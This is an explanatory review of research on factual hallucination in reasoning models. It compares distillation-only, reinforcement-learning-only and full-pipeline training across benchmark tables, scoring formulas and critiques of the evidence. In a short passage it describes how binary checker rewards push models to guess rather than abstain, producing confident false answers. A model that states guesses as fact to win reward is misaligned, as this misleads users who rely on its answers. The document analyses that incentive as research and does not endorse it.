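# Hallucination in distillation-only and reinforcement-trained reasoning models

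## Two ways to train a reasoning model, and how wrong answers are counted

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Nothing in this procedure separates true sentences from false ones, and language models often produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Here, hallucination means only a false answer or claim that a model states as if it were true.

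Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. A pair of markers encloses the trace, which the model generates token by token, just as it generates the response. Each token of the trace becomes input for everything after it, so an early step can influence the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this on harmful requests in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that when they held a trace fixed, repeated samples from a model varied much less in whether they complied or refused. However, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that a displayed rationale is generated text and may not accurately describe the model's internal computation.

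Developers teach models to write reasoning traces by having them imitate a stronger model, by reinforcement learning, or by both. Imitation alone is cheap, and many small reasoning models that people can run on their own hardware learned that way. Several research groups have reported that such models give more false answers to factual questions than models that also went through reinforcement learning. To judge that claim, readers need to know what each kind of training rewards and what the researchers counted as a false answer.

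### Imitating a teacher's text

Written-trace distillation needs a teacher, which already writes good reasoning traces, and a student, which does not. Developers put a large set of questions to the teacher and save its full output, trace and answer together. They usually throw away the samples that reached a wrong answer. Then they fine-tune the student on what remains, meaning that they continue the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific body of text. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, fine-tuning minimises

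$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the student most strongly on the tokens it was least able to predict. Such a token may be part of a clever step in a maths problem or a date in a passage about a minor historical figure.

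This formula counts tokens from false sentences the same as tokens from true ones. The only protection is the filter the developers applied beforehand, which often checks only the final answer. The student also trains with the teacher's text as its context, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

In on-policy distillation, described in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. Training narrows the gap between the two models' token probabilities on the student's text, which can be measured in several ways. Some small models were trained with both kinds of distillation. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which had no reinforcement learning.

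### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can verify, so it needs no teacher model. An answer might be a number, a multiple-choice option, or code that must pass tests. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text from web pages and books (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

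At each training step they drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each. A rule-based checker gave an answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it did not, with a further reward for putting the trace between the required markers. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group of 16. For an answer with reward $r_i$ the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

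Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect. To keep the process stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and adds a small penalty for drifting from a recent copy of the model.

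DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps without showing the model examples of good reasoning. The model's reasoning traces grew longer over the run and began to include rechecking and changes of approach, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the reward alone.

The reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. This does no harm on competition maths, but only measurement can show whether the habit carries over to questions about people and dates.

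### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an RL-only model. Its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, through a pipeline that alternates imitation with reinforcement learning:

1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote traces for a few thousand questions. The developers kept the correct and readable ones, had human annotators and another DeepSeek model rework them into a conversational style, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result.
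2. Reinforcement learning with a checker followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The model from that stage answered a much larger set of questions, several times each, and the developers kept only the correct answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added about 200,000 others covering writing, translation, factual question answering and similar tasks. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole set.
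4. A last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. In the final 400, the reward also came from models trained to predict which responses are more helpful or safer.

Only the fourth stage applied reinforcement learning to open factual questions, which made up some of its helpfulness prompts. The signal was weak because the reward model was trained on another language model's preferences, so it could penalise a false date only as far as the other model could detect it.

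The dataset from the third stage holds 804,745 samples, averaging about 5,400 tokens. Three quarters of them are maths and code, and about 178,000 are in a general category that includes the factual questions. DeepSeek made its distilled students by fine-tuning six open models on this dataset for two to three passes each. Four came from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama family (8 and 70 billion). DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning would have improved the students substantially, but didn't apply it because it wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

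So the students are distillation-only models, and DeepSeek-R1 is a full-pipeline model whose training included the same 800,000 samples. This makes the family useful for studying the effect of reinforcement learning, but the models also differ in size and starting point. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the largest student has 70 billion. The two smallest Qwen students started from models specialised for maths, and the larger Llama student started from one that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

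The word "teacher" is also imprecise here. Guo and colleagues say the samples were generated with DeepSeek-R1, but in describing the dataset they trace the reasoning samples to the intermediate model from the second stage, and some of the other samples to data made for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model. A false belief in a student could therefore have come from any of several sources, or from the student's starting model.

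One pair of models in the paper does share a starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. Guo and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps, and the other by distillation. They compared the two on maths, science and coding but published no factual-question scores for either, leaving that measurement to outside researchers.

Most of that outside work groups models by training method. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three methods: reinforcement learning alone, distillation alone, and the full pipeline, which they describe as standard for companies' flagship models. These three methods recur throughout the literature. Yu and colleagues warn that grouping models this way does not isolate a cause, because data, rewards and optimisation settings usually change along with the method.

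### Counting false answers

Researchers need questions with undisputed answers to test whether a model gives false ones. The two sets they use most are SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI built SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid annotators wrote each question with an answer that would not change over time, then looked at four attempts by OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right or declined to answer, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator answered independently, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the set is faulty. Because they selected questions that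 models of the time got wrong, a low score on SimpleQA is weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use, and the set is better for comparing models with each other.

SimpleQA's automated grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that neither contains the reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", is not attempted. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. For example, if a question asks which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match, a response that names the right man but adds that another may also have scored is incorrect. The incorrect class is therefore slightly broader than hallucination in the strict sense of a falsehood stated as true.

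TriviaQA is older and easier. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it as a reading test, with 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts and about six documents per question in which a program could look for the answer. Yao and colleagues turned it into a memory test by asking each model 17,944 of the questions without the documents. They also replaced the original exact-match scoring with a language model as judge. Exact matching would have marked "Brunei" wrong on one question, for instance, because the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", a name for Brunei.

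Let $C$, $I$ and $N$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+I+N}, \qquad \text{abstention rate} = \frac{N}{C+I+N},$$

$$\text{false answers, share of all questions} = \frac{I}{C+I+N},$$

$$\text{false answers, share of attempted questions} = \frac{I}{C+I}.$$

Accuracy, the abstention rate and the share of all questions answered wrongly add up to 100%. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how the remaining questions divide between abstentions and wrong answers, as this example with invented numbers shows.

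| Invented example, 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 300 |
| Incorrect | 650 | 200 |
| Not attempted | 50 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Abstention rate | 5% | 50% |
| False answers, share of all questions | 65% | 20% |
| False answers, share of attempted questions | 68% | 40% |

These models are equally accurate, but Model A gives more than three times as many false answers. Real models come close to this. Wei and colleagues found two OpenAI models with accuracies of 8.6% and 8.1% that answered 90.5% and 63.4% of the questions falsely. Among the questions they attempted, the false shares were about 91% and 89%. The second model abstained far more often but was hardly more reliable when it answered, so a study should ideally report false answers as a share of both all questions and attempted questions.

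Combining correct answers, abstentions and false answers into one score requires deciding how heavily to penalize a false answer. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a false one. A model that is right with probability $q$ then raises its expected score by answering only if $q > p/(1+p)$. With $p = 9$, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. With $p = 0$, the score is plain accuracy, and the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right, as was also the case under the checker that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

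Many published comparisons report only accuracy, including those of Yao and colleagues on both question sets. When accuracy falls after reasoning training in such a study, the model may be giving more false answers or abstaining more, and readers cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

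## Factual accuracy of released models before and after reasoning training

In early 2025, DeepSeek found that reasoning training had raised its model's score on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. To test whether the training method could explain such differences, Yao and colleagues paired each of 12 released reasoning models with a related model that does not write a reasoning trace, and asked both the same factual questions.

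### Twelve pairs of models

They preferred to use the model each developer had started from as the baseline, but they could not always get it. DeepSeek-V3-Base was too expensive for them to run and no online service offered it, so they compared DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The developers of GLM-4-Z1-9B had not released its starting model, so they used GLM-4-9B, a chat model from the same family, instead. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and they compared its two modes.

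Several of the other baselines are base models, which have only learned to continue text and do not reliably answer questions in a usable format. Yao and colleagues therefore gave each base model three worked examples first. They gave chat models the same examples inside the user's message.

Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, graded both tests using the grading instructions Wei and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA. The table gives the percentage of answers it marked correct, first for the baseline and then for the reasoning model.

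| Training | Baseline → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Change in the mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 | +3.5 |
| Full pipeline | Qwen3-32B, trace off → trace on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 | +2.5 |
| Full pipeline | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 | +1.7 |
| Full pipeline | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 | +1.7 |
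| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 | −16.5 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 | −9.8 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 | −4.7 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | −2.8 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | −1.7 |
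| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | −9.6 |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | −2.0 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | −0.4 |

Yao and colleagues published the mean only for the distilled models, and the other entries in the last column are calculated from their scores. The TriviaQA baseline for MiMo-7B-Base is in doubt because the accuracy table lists 45.4%, while a later table in their paper lists 53.9%. The later table's other entries match the TriviaQA accuracies. With the higher figure, MiMo's loss on TriviaQA would be 38.4 points instead of 29.9.

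### Who gained and who lost

All four full-pipeline models beat their baselines on both tests. All five distilled models averaged lower than their baselines across the two tests, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The worst case is DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, which fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA, or about 2,900 fewer correct answers.

The distilled models lost accuracy on different benchmarks, though. The Llama-70B and Qwen3-14B students gained a little on TriviaQA and lost on SimpleQA, while the Qwen-14B student lost 5.7 points on TriviaQA and hardly changed on SimpleQA.

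The RL-only models did even worse, losing 5.6, 20.1 and 29.9 points on TriviaQA. Their only gain was DeepMath-Zero's 0.6 points on SimpleQA. These results don't support the conclusion that reinforcement learning protects factual accuracy and imitation damages it. If training protects the full-pipeline models, the protection must come from combining the two methods or from something else those models share.

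Two of the rows allow a more direct comparison because both models started from Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one by imitation, and the DAPO team trained the other, DAPO-Qwen-32B, by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model kept more of the starting model's accuracy, scoring 7.4% against 5.9% on SimpleQA and 63.0% against 58.5% on TriviaQA. Guo and colleagues trained a similar pair from Qwen2.5-32B but published no factual scores for either model. The comparison here is only a partial substitute because its two models came from different teams and were trained on different questions.

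Smaller models also seem to lose more accuracy. Among the distilled models, the 8-billion-parameter one lost far more than the rest, and among the RL-only models, the two with 7 billion parameters lost more than the one with 32 billion. The full-pipeline group has only one small model, GLM-4-Z1-9B, and its baseline is a substitute. A fair comparison of methods would need small models of every kind, which the released models don't include.

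The losses after distillation agree with an earlier result in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a report from late 2024 on attempts to reproduce OpenAI's o1. After fine-tuning on distilled reasoning, scores on three sets of factual questions in Chinese and English fell from 10.58% to 10.41%, from 47.08% to 45.76%, and from 69.08% to 62.65%. Only the last drop is large. On other benchmarks, Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination after both reinforcement learning and distillation.

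Yao and colleagues explain each group's result differently. They think full-pipeline models benefit from writing out what they know, reinforcement learning without an imitation stage is unstable, and imitation teaches the student the form of reasoning but not how to search its own memory and try again. The accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they also looked for support in the models' traces, calibration and parameters.

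### How large a gain could be chance

Some of the gains in the first group are small enough that the choice of questions might explain them. A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and a different sample of the same kind would give slightly different scores. If a baseline has accuracy $p_1$ and a reasoning model has accuracy $p_2$, each on $n$ questions, and the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

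$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Take GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B on SimpleQA, with $p_1 = 0.084$, $p_2 = 0.090$ and $n = 4{,}326$. The standard error is 0.61 points and the gain is 0.6 points, so the gain is about one standard error, and chance alone would often produce a difference that size. On TriviaQA, with its 17,944 questions, the same pair has a standard error of 0.49 points and a gain of 2.7, which is more than five standard errors. The same calculation for all four full-pipeline models gives:

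| Full-pipeline model | SimpleQA gain | In standard errors | TriviaQA gain | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

Treating the two models in a pair as independent is a simplification, because both answered the same questions. Suppose the reasoning model correctly answers $b$ questions that its baseline missed and misses $c$ questions that its baseline got right. The gain is $b - c$ questions, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b + c}$. For GLM-4-Z1-32B on SimpleQA, the gain is about 26 questions. If the two models' successes were unrelated, $b + c$ would be about 690 and the standard error about 26 questions, as above. But a model and its descendant usually know many of the same things. If $b + c$ were only 200, the standard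 error would be 14 and the gain nearly two standard errors. The published tables contain only totals, so readers can't calculate $b + c$.

The TriviaQA gains and most of the losses are too large for sampling error to explain. The smallest loss, 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B, is only about one standard error of the mean of the two tests.

Although only 12 pairs cover the three training methods, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. On the mean of the two tests, the four full-pipeline models gained and the other eight did not. If the method made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 495, the number of ways to pick four pairs out of 12. The pairs aren't fully independent, because Qwen2.5-32B is the baseline in two of them and four of the distilled models learned from the same dataset. It is also uncertain whether the training method caused the pattern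 or something else that went along with the method did.

### What the baselines measure

The choice of baselines is the most serious candidate for a confound. Three of the four full-pipeline models are compared with baselines that already answer questions as chat assistants (DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-9B, and Qwen3-32B with its trace switched off), while most of the models that lost accuracy are compared with base models. This could tilt the results. After three worked examples, a base model tends to answer the next question even when it can only guess. A chat assistant may decline, which can lower its score when only correct answers count and make it easier for the reasoning model to show a gain.

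The Qwen3-32B pair is the clearest problem, because it compares one trained model in two modes. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the training of its largest models in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It has four stages:

1. The developers fine-tuned the model on traces for maths, code, logic and science problems. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, had written the traces, and the developers removed those with wrong answers, those that relied on obvious guesswork, and several other kinds. They kept this stage as short as they could, to leave room for the next one.
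2. They applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without traces, so that it would work in both modes.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, this time on a wide range of general tasks.

Qwen3-32B with its trace off has therefore been through all four stages. Both modes use the same parameters, so the 4.0 points it gains on TriviaQA with the trace on measure the benefit of writing a trace before answering, not the effect of training. Yu and colleagues summarise some later evidence for this kind of benefit, from a 2026 experiment that ran one Qwen3 model in both modes on the same questions. The model did better overall with the trace on, but it got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the trace. The prompts and sampling settings also differed between the modes.

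Qwen3-14B-Base scored 7.8% on SimpleQA, higher than Qwen3-32B in either mode (5.8% and 6.7%), even though Qwen3-32B has more than twice as many parameters. Qwen3-32B-Base very likely contained at least as much knowledge as Qwen3-14B-Base. In the Qwen team's own tests, it scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects (83.61 to 81.05), and on the harder SuperGPQA (39.78 to 34.27). If Qwen3-32B-Base scored 7.8% or more on SimpleQA, then the full-pipeline model lost accuracy there relative to its base model, just as the distilled Qwen3-14B did.

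The two Qwen3 models also look alike on TriviaQA. Qwen3-14B scored 1.7 points above its base. Qwen3-32B scored 65.1%, which is more than 1.7 points above the 14B base, as expected of a larger model. Qwen3 is the only family in the study whose developers trained both a full-pipeline model and a distilled model under one programme, and its results give little evidence of a difference between the two methods.

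DeepSeek-R1's baseline, DeepSeek-V3, has a similar weakness. Both models were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so DeepSeek-V3's score doesn't show what DeepSeek-V3-Base would have scored. DeepSeek-R1's 4.7-point gain over DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA shows only that DeepSeek's reasoning pipeline left the model with better factual recall than the chat pipeline did.

GLM-4-Z1-32B is the only full-pipeline model with a base model as its baseline. It gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and a doubtful 0.6 on SimpleQA, so the claim that a full pipeline raises accuracy above the starting model rests mainly on one model's result on one test.

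The groups' training also differs in ways other than whether it included reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1 both had a final round of reinforcement learning on general tasks, which the RL-only and distilled models did not. Either that round or the ordinary chat data mixed in before it could have preserved the models' factual accuracy, and reinforcement learning on maths might have contributed nothing. The imitation stage also differed between these two models. The Qwen team aimed for a first stage with as few samples as possible, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was trained to imitate about 800,000 samples before its last round of reinforcement learning.

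### Accuracy, false answers and the judge

Yao and colleagues also drew conclusions about hallucination from accuracy alone, although their judge could mark a response as not attempted. The problem is worst on SimpleQA, where most of these models answer fewer than one question in ten correctly. Qwen3-32B's accuracy there rises from 5.8% to 6.7% when the trace is on. If it had declined 30% of the questions with the trace off and 20% with it on (both rates are hypothetical), its false answers would have risen from 64.2% to 73.3% of all questions, even though its accuracy improved. If those rates had been reversed, false answers would have fallen by about 11 points.

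The drop in accuracy on TriviaQA is large enough to leave less doubt that false answers increased. Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.2% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 36.8% falsely. Its distilled student answered 47.2% correctly, so it would have had to decline at least 16% of the questions to keep its false answers to 36.8% or less. That much caution seems unlikely in a student that imitated DeepSeek's traces, which DeepSeek had filtered for correct final answers, but the paper has no figures that would settle the question.

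A model can also fail by never reaching an answer, which is neither a false answer nor a deliberate abstention. Yao and colleagues report a case in which DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation until it reached its length limit. A user who sees only the final response would get no answer, although the trace contains a falsehood. A model that often fails this way will lose a lot of accuracy without stating many false answers, which may partly explain the very large accuracy losses in RL-only models.

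The judge also adds some noise. Qwen3-32B graded its own answers as well as the other models', and Yu and colleagues warn that a judge and a model from the same family can make the same mistakes. The risk is smaller here than in some studies because the judge was given the reference answers. But Qwen3-32B's gain on SimpleQA amounts to about 39 questions out of 4,326, and GLM-4-Z1-32B's to about 26. Slight leniency toward one style of response could account for differences that small. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and say others should repeat the grading with different judges.

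The models also ran under different sampling settings. Qwen3-32B ran at a temperature of 0.6 with its trace on and 0.7 with it off. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable tokens more often. The temperature probably matters less than the baselines, but it also changed along with the training method.

### How Qwen3-14B learned to reason

Yao and colleagues describe their third group as models that were only fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, which is right for the four DeepSeek students but not quite right for Qwen3-14B. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled in two phases. The student first trained on text that larger models had written, with and without reasoning traces. It then went through on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher.

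Qwen3-14B is still a distillation-only model because it had no reinforcement learning of its own. Its developers chose distillation because, in preliminary experiments, it gave better results than the four-stage training and took a tenth of the computing time. However, results from Qwen3-14B do not show the effect of written-trace distillation alone.

Qwen3-14B also had the smallest loss of the distilled models, and that loss becomes a gain if the results are averaged differently. Yao and colleagues gave SimpleQA and TriviaQA equal weight, although TriviaQA has four times as many questions. Qwen3-14B answered about 112 fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than its base model and about 305 more TriviaQA questions, so it improved by nearly a point if every question counts equally. By the same count, the Llama-70B student is almost level with its base model, with about 216 fewer correct answers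 on SimpleQA and 197 more on TriviaQA. Neither average is the correct one, since the two tests measure recall of facts that differ greatly in difficulty. It would be more informative to say that Qwen3-14B lost accuracy on obscure facts and gained some on familiar ones.

Excluding Qwen3-14B leaves four distilled models, which had different starting models but all learned from DeepSeek's dataset. Their average scores on the two tests fell by 1.7 to 9.6 points. A dataset from another teacher, or one filtered differently, might lower scores by more or less.

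### What the distilled pairs do establish

The DeepSeek students are in one respect better evidence than the full-pipeline models, because Yao and colleagues compared each student with the public model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a known dataset to make it. Apart from the prompts and sampling settings, only the fine-tuning differs between the two models in each pair. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores 16 points below Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, so it's reasonable to conclude that the fine-tuning lowered its accuracy.

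The Llama-70B student scored 16.9% on SimpleQA, down from 21.9% for its starting model, a loss of nearly six standard errors. Yao and colleagues label the starting model a base model, but Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions. The loss in this pair is therefore not just the usual difference between a base model that always guesses and an assistant that sometimes declines. The student gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA, so the damage seems to have been limited to less familiar facts.

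We can't tell from the pairs which part of the fine-tuning was responsible. The dataset contained long traces, ordinary chat answers, a lot of maths and code, and the teacher's own factual errors. Fine-tuning on any large collection of text may also cause a model to lose some of what it knew. Testing whether the reasoning traces did the harm would require fine-tuning a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B on an equally large set of answers without traces. To find out whether reinforcement learning would have repaired the harm, someone would have to train the student further with reinforcement learning and test it again.

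Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they relied on released models "without conducting the post-training pipeline by ourselves" because a university laboratory could not afford to do so. They therefore could not control the text each model first learned from, its instruction data or its training schedule, and they call for stricter experiments. Even so, they word their conclusion more strongly, naming training by imitation alone and by reinforcement learning alone as the main causes of hallucination in reasoning models. They also note that short factual questions may not represent long answers, conversations, or systems that look up documents. The study dates from May 2025, so its numbers describe models that are now more than a year old.

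### A stricter standard for the evidence

Yu and colleagues have proposed a test that a study should pass before anyone says that better reasoning costs factual reliability. They call it the matched joint adverse-effect test. For a comparison $j$, let $\Delta R_j$ be the change in reasoning ability that some intervention produces and $\Delta F_j$ the change in factual reliability, with higher values better on both. The adverse effect is present when

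$$\Delta R_j > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F_j < -\delta_F,$$

where $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that would matter in practice. The researchers have to choose both before they see the results. They also have to show that the whole confidence region for the two changes taken together lies beyond these margins.

Suppose a team decides that the smallest changes that matter are a gain of 5 points on a maths test and a loss of 2 points on TriviaQA. A model that gained 20 points in maths and lost 16 on TriviaQA would show the effect if the uncertainty was small, but one that gained 20 and lost 1 would not.

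The two arms of a training experiment must start from the same model and differ only in the intervention under test, and researchers must evaluate both with the same questions and graders. A long trace or the label "reasoning model" is not a measure of reasoning ability.

In a review of work available by 30 August 2026, Yu and colleagues applied this test to 58 sources, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from a further search. None passed, even after they dropped the requirements about margins and confidence regions. The study by Yao and colleagues, one of the 58, fails because it compares 12 separately trained systems whose data, rewards and optimisation settings all vary together, and because it has no measure of reasoning ability to compare with the factual scores.

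Yu and colleagues say that failing the test leaves the question open and is not evidence that reasoning training does no harm. Most of the 58 sources were designed to answer other questions, and a study can be sound without meeting this standard. The manuscript is unpublished, and its summary of the 12 pairs is slightly inaccurate. It describes most of the RL-only and distilled models as declining on both tests, but by the published accuracies only four of the eight did: MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DAPO-Qwen-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

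The test also checks whether a single change makes reasoning better and factual answers worse, which is a slightly different question from how distillation compares with a full pipeline. To compare the two kinds of training, a team would need to take one starting model, train one copy by imitation and another by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and report correct answers, false answers and abstentions for both. Yu and colleagues recommend a similar design for testing whether rewards encourage guessing. They suggest assigning the rewards at random to copies of one base model, keeping the data, computing budget and evaluation fixed, and repeating the training several times so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

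## Comparisons that rank the training methods differently

Yao and colleagues found that accuracy rose in full-pipeline models and fell in distilled ones. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, the preprint of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng (2025) instead found that hallucination rose after both reinforcement learning and distillation. Both studies include DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. R1 did better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests but worse on all three of Li and Ng's, so at least part of the conflict must come from the tests.

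### Li and Ng's comparison

Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with six models that answer directly. They paired DeepSeek-V3 with R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. The other four reasoning models were distilled from R1. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. They paired each of these four with the chat model of the same family and size.

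They used three tests, none of which reports abstentions separately:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether each answer is truthful.
- HalluQA applies the same method to 450 questions in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- The question-answering part of HaluEval has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers. The model has to pick the correct one, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong picks.

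Li and Ng report that hallucination was dramatically higher after both kinds of training. Their table of scores covers both models in three of the six pairs. It also includes two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that they left out of the paired comparison. Subtracting the published scores from 100 gives these hallucination rates:

| Pair (direct answer → reasoning) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
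|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 29.4 → 48.2 | 40.9 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 → 93.1 | 61.6 → 88.4 | 68.0 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 85.4 | 87.8 → 95.4 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0 → 37.6 | 37.4 → 29.8 | 46.9 → 44.0 |

For two other pairs, the table lists only the reasoning model. QwQ-32B hallucinated on 76.8%, 70.4% and 76.3% of the questions in the three tests, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hallucinated on 81.8%, 75.2% and 79.8%.

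R1's losses are roughly 3, 28 and 2 standard errors, too large to be chance. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. Its gain on HaluEval is about 11 standard errors, while the other two are within the range of chance. OpenAI has not published how the two models are related, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but it still counts against the general claim that reinforcement learning increases hallucination.

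The rise for the two small students is much larger, but they are not compared with the models they were trained from. DeepSeek started the 7-billion-parameter student from a maths-specialised model and the Llama student from a base model. Chat training can also shift these scores. In the same table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated more than Qwen2.5-7B-Base on every test, by 1.5 to 9.6 points.

The HaluEval figures are also hard to trust. Random guessing between two answers would be wrong about half the time, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong 88.4% of the time. It seems more likely that many of its responses contained no answer the scoring could use than that it strongly preferred the false candidate. The prompt told models to put only the final answer between a pair of markers, which a distilled model that had learned DeepSeek's format might not do. If so, the test counted formatting failures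 as hallucinations. R1's rate of 48.2% is close to chance, which is odd for such a capable model and may have the same cause.

Li and Ng also looked at where R1 went wrong. They drew 200 HaluEval questions at random from those that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and sorted R1's errors by hand into four types:

1. In most cases an incorrect step in the trace led to the wrong answer.
2. The next most common type was a correct trace followed by a wrong final answer.
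3. In some cases the trace contained enough to reach the right answer, but the model went on reasoning and ended up with the wrong one.
4. The remaining cases included incomplete output and mismatches between the model's answer and the reference.

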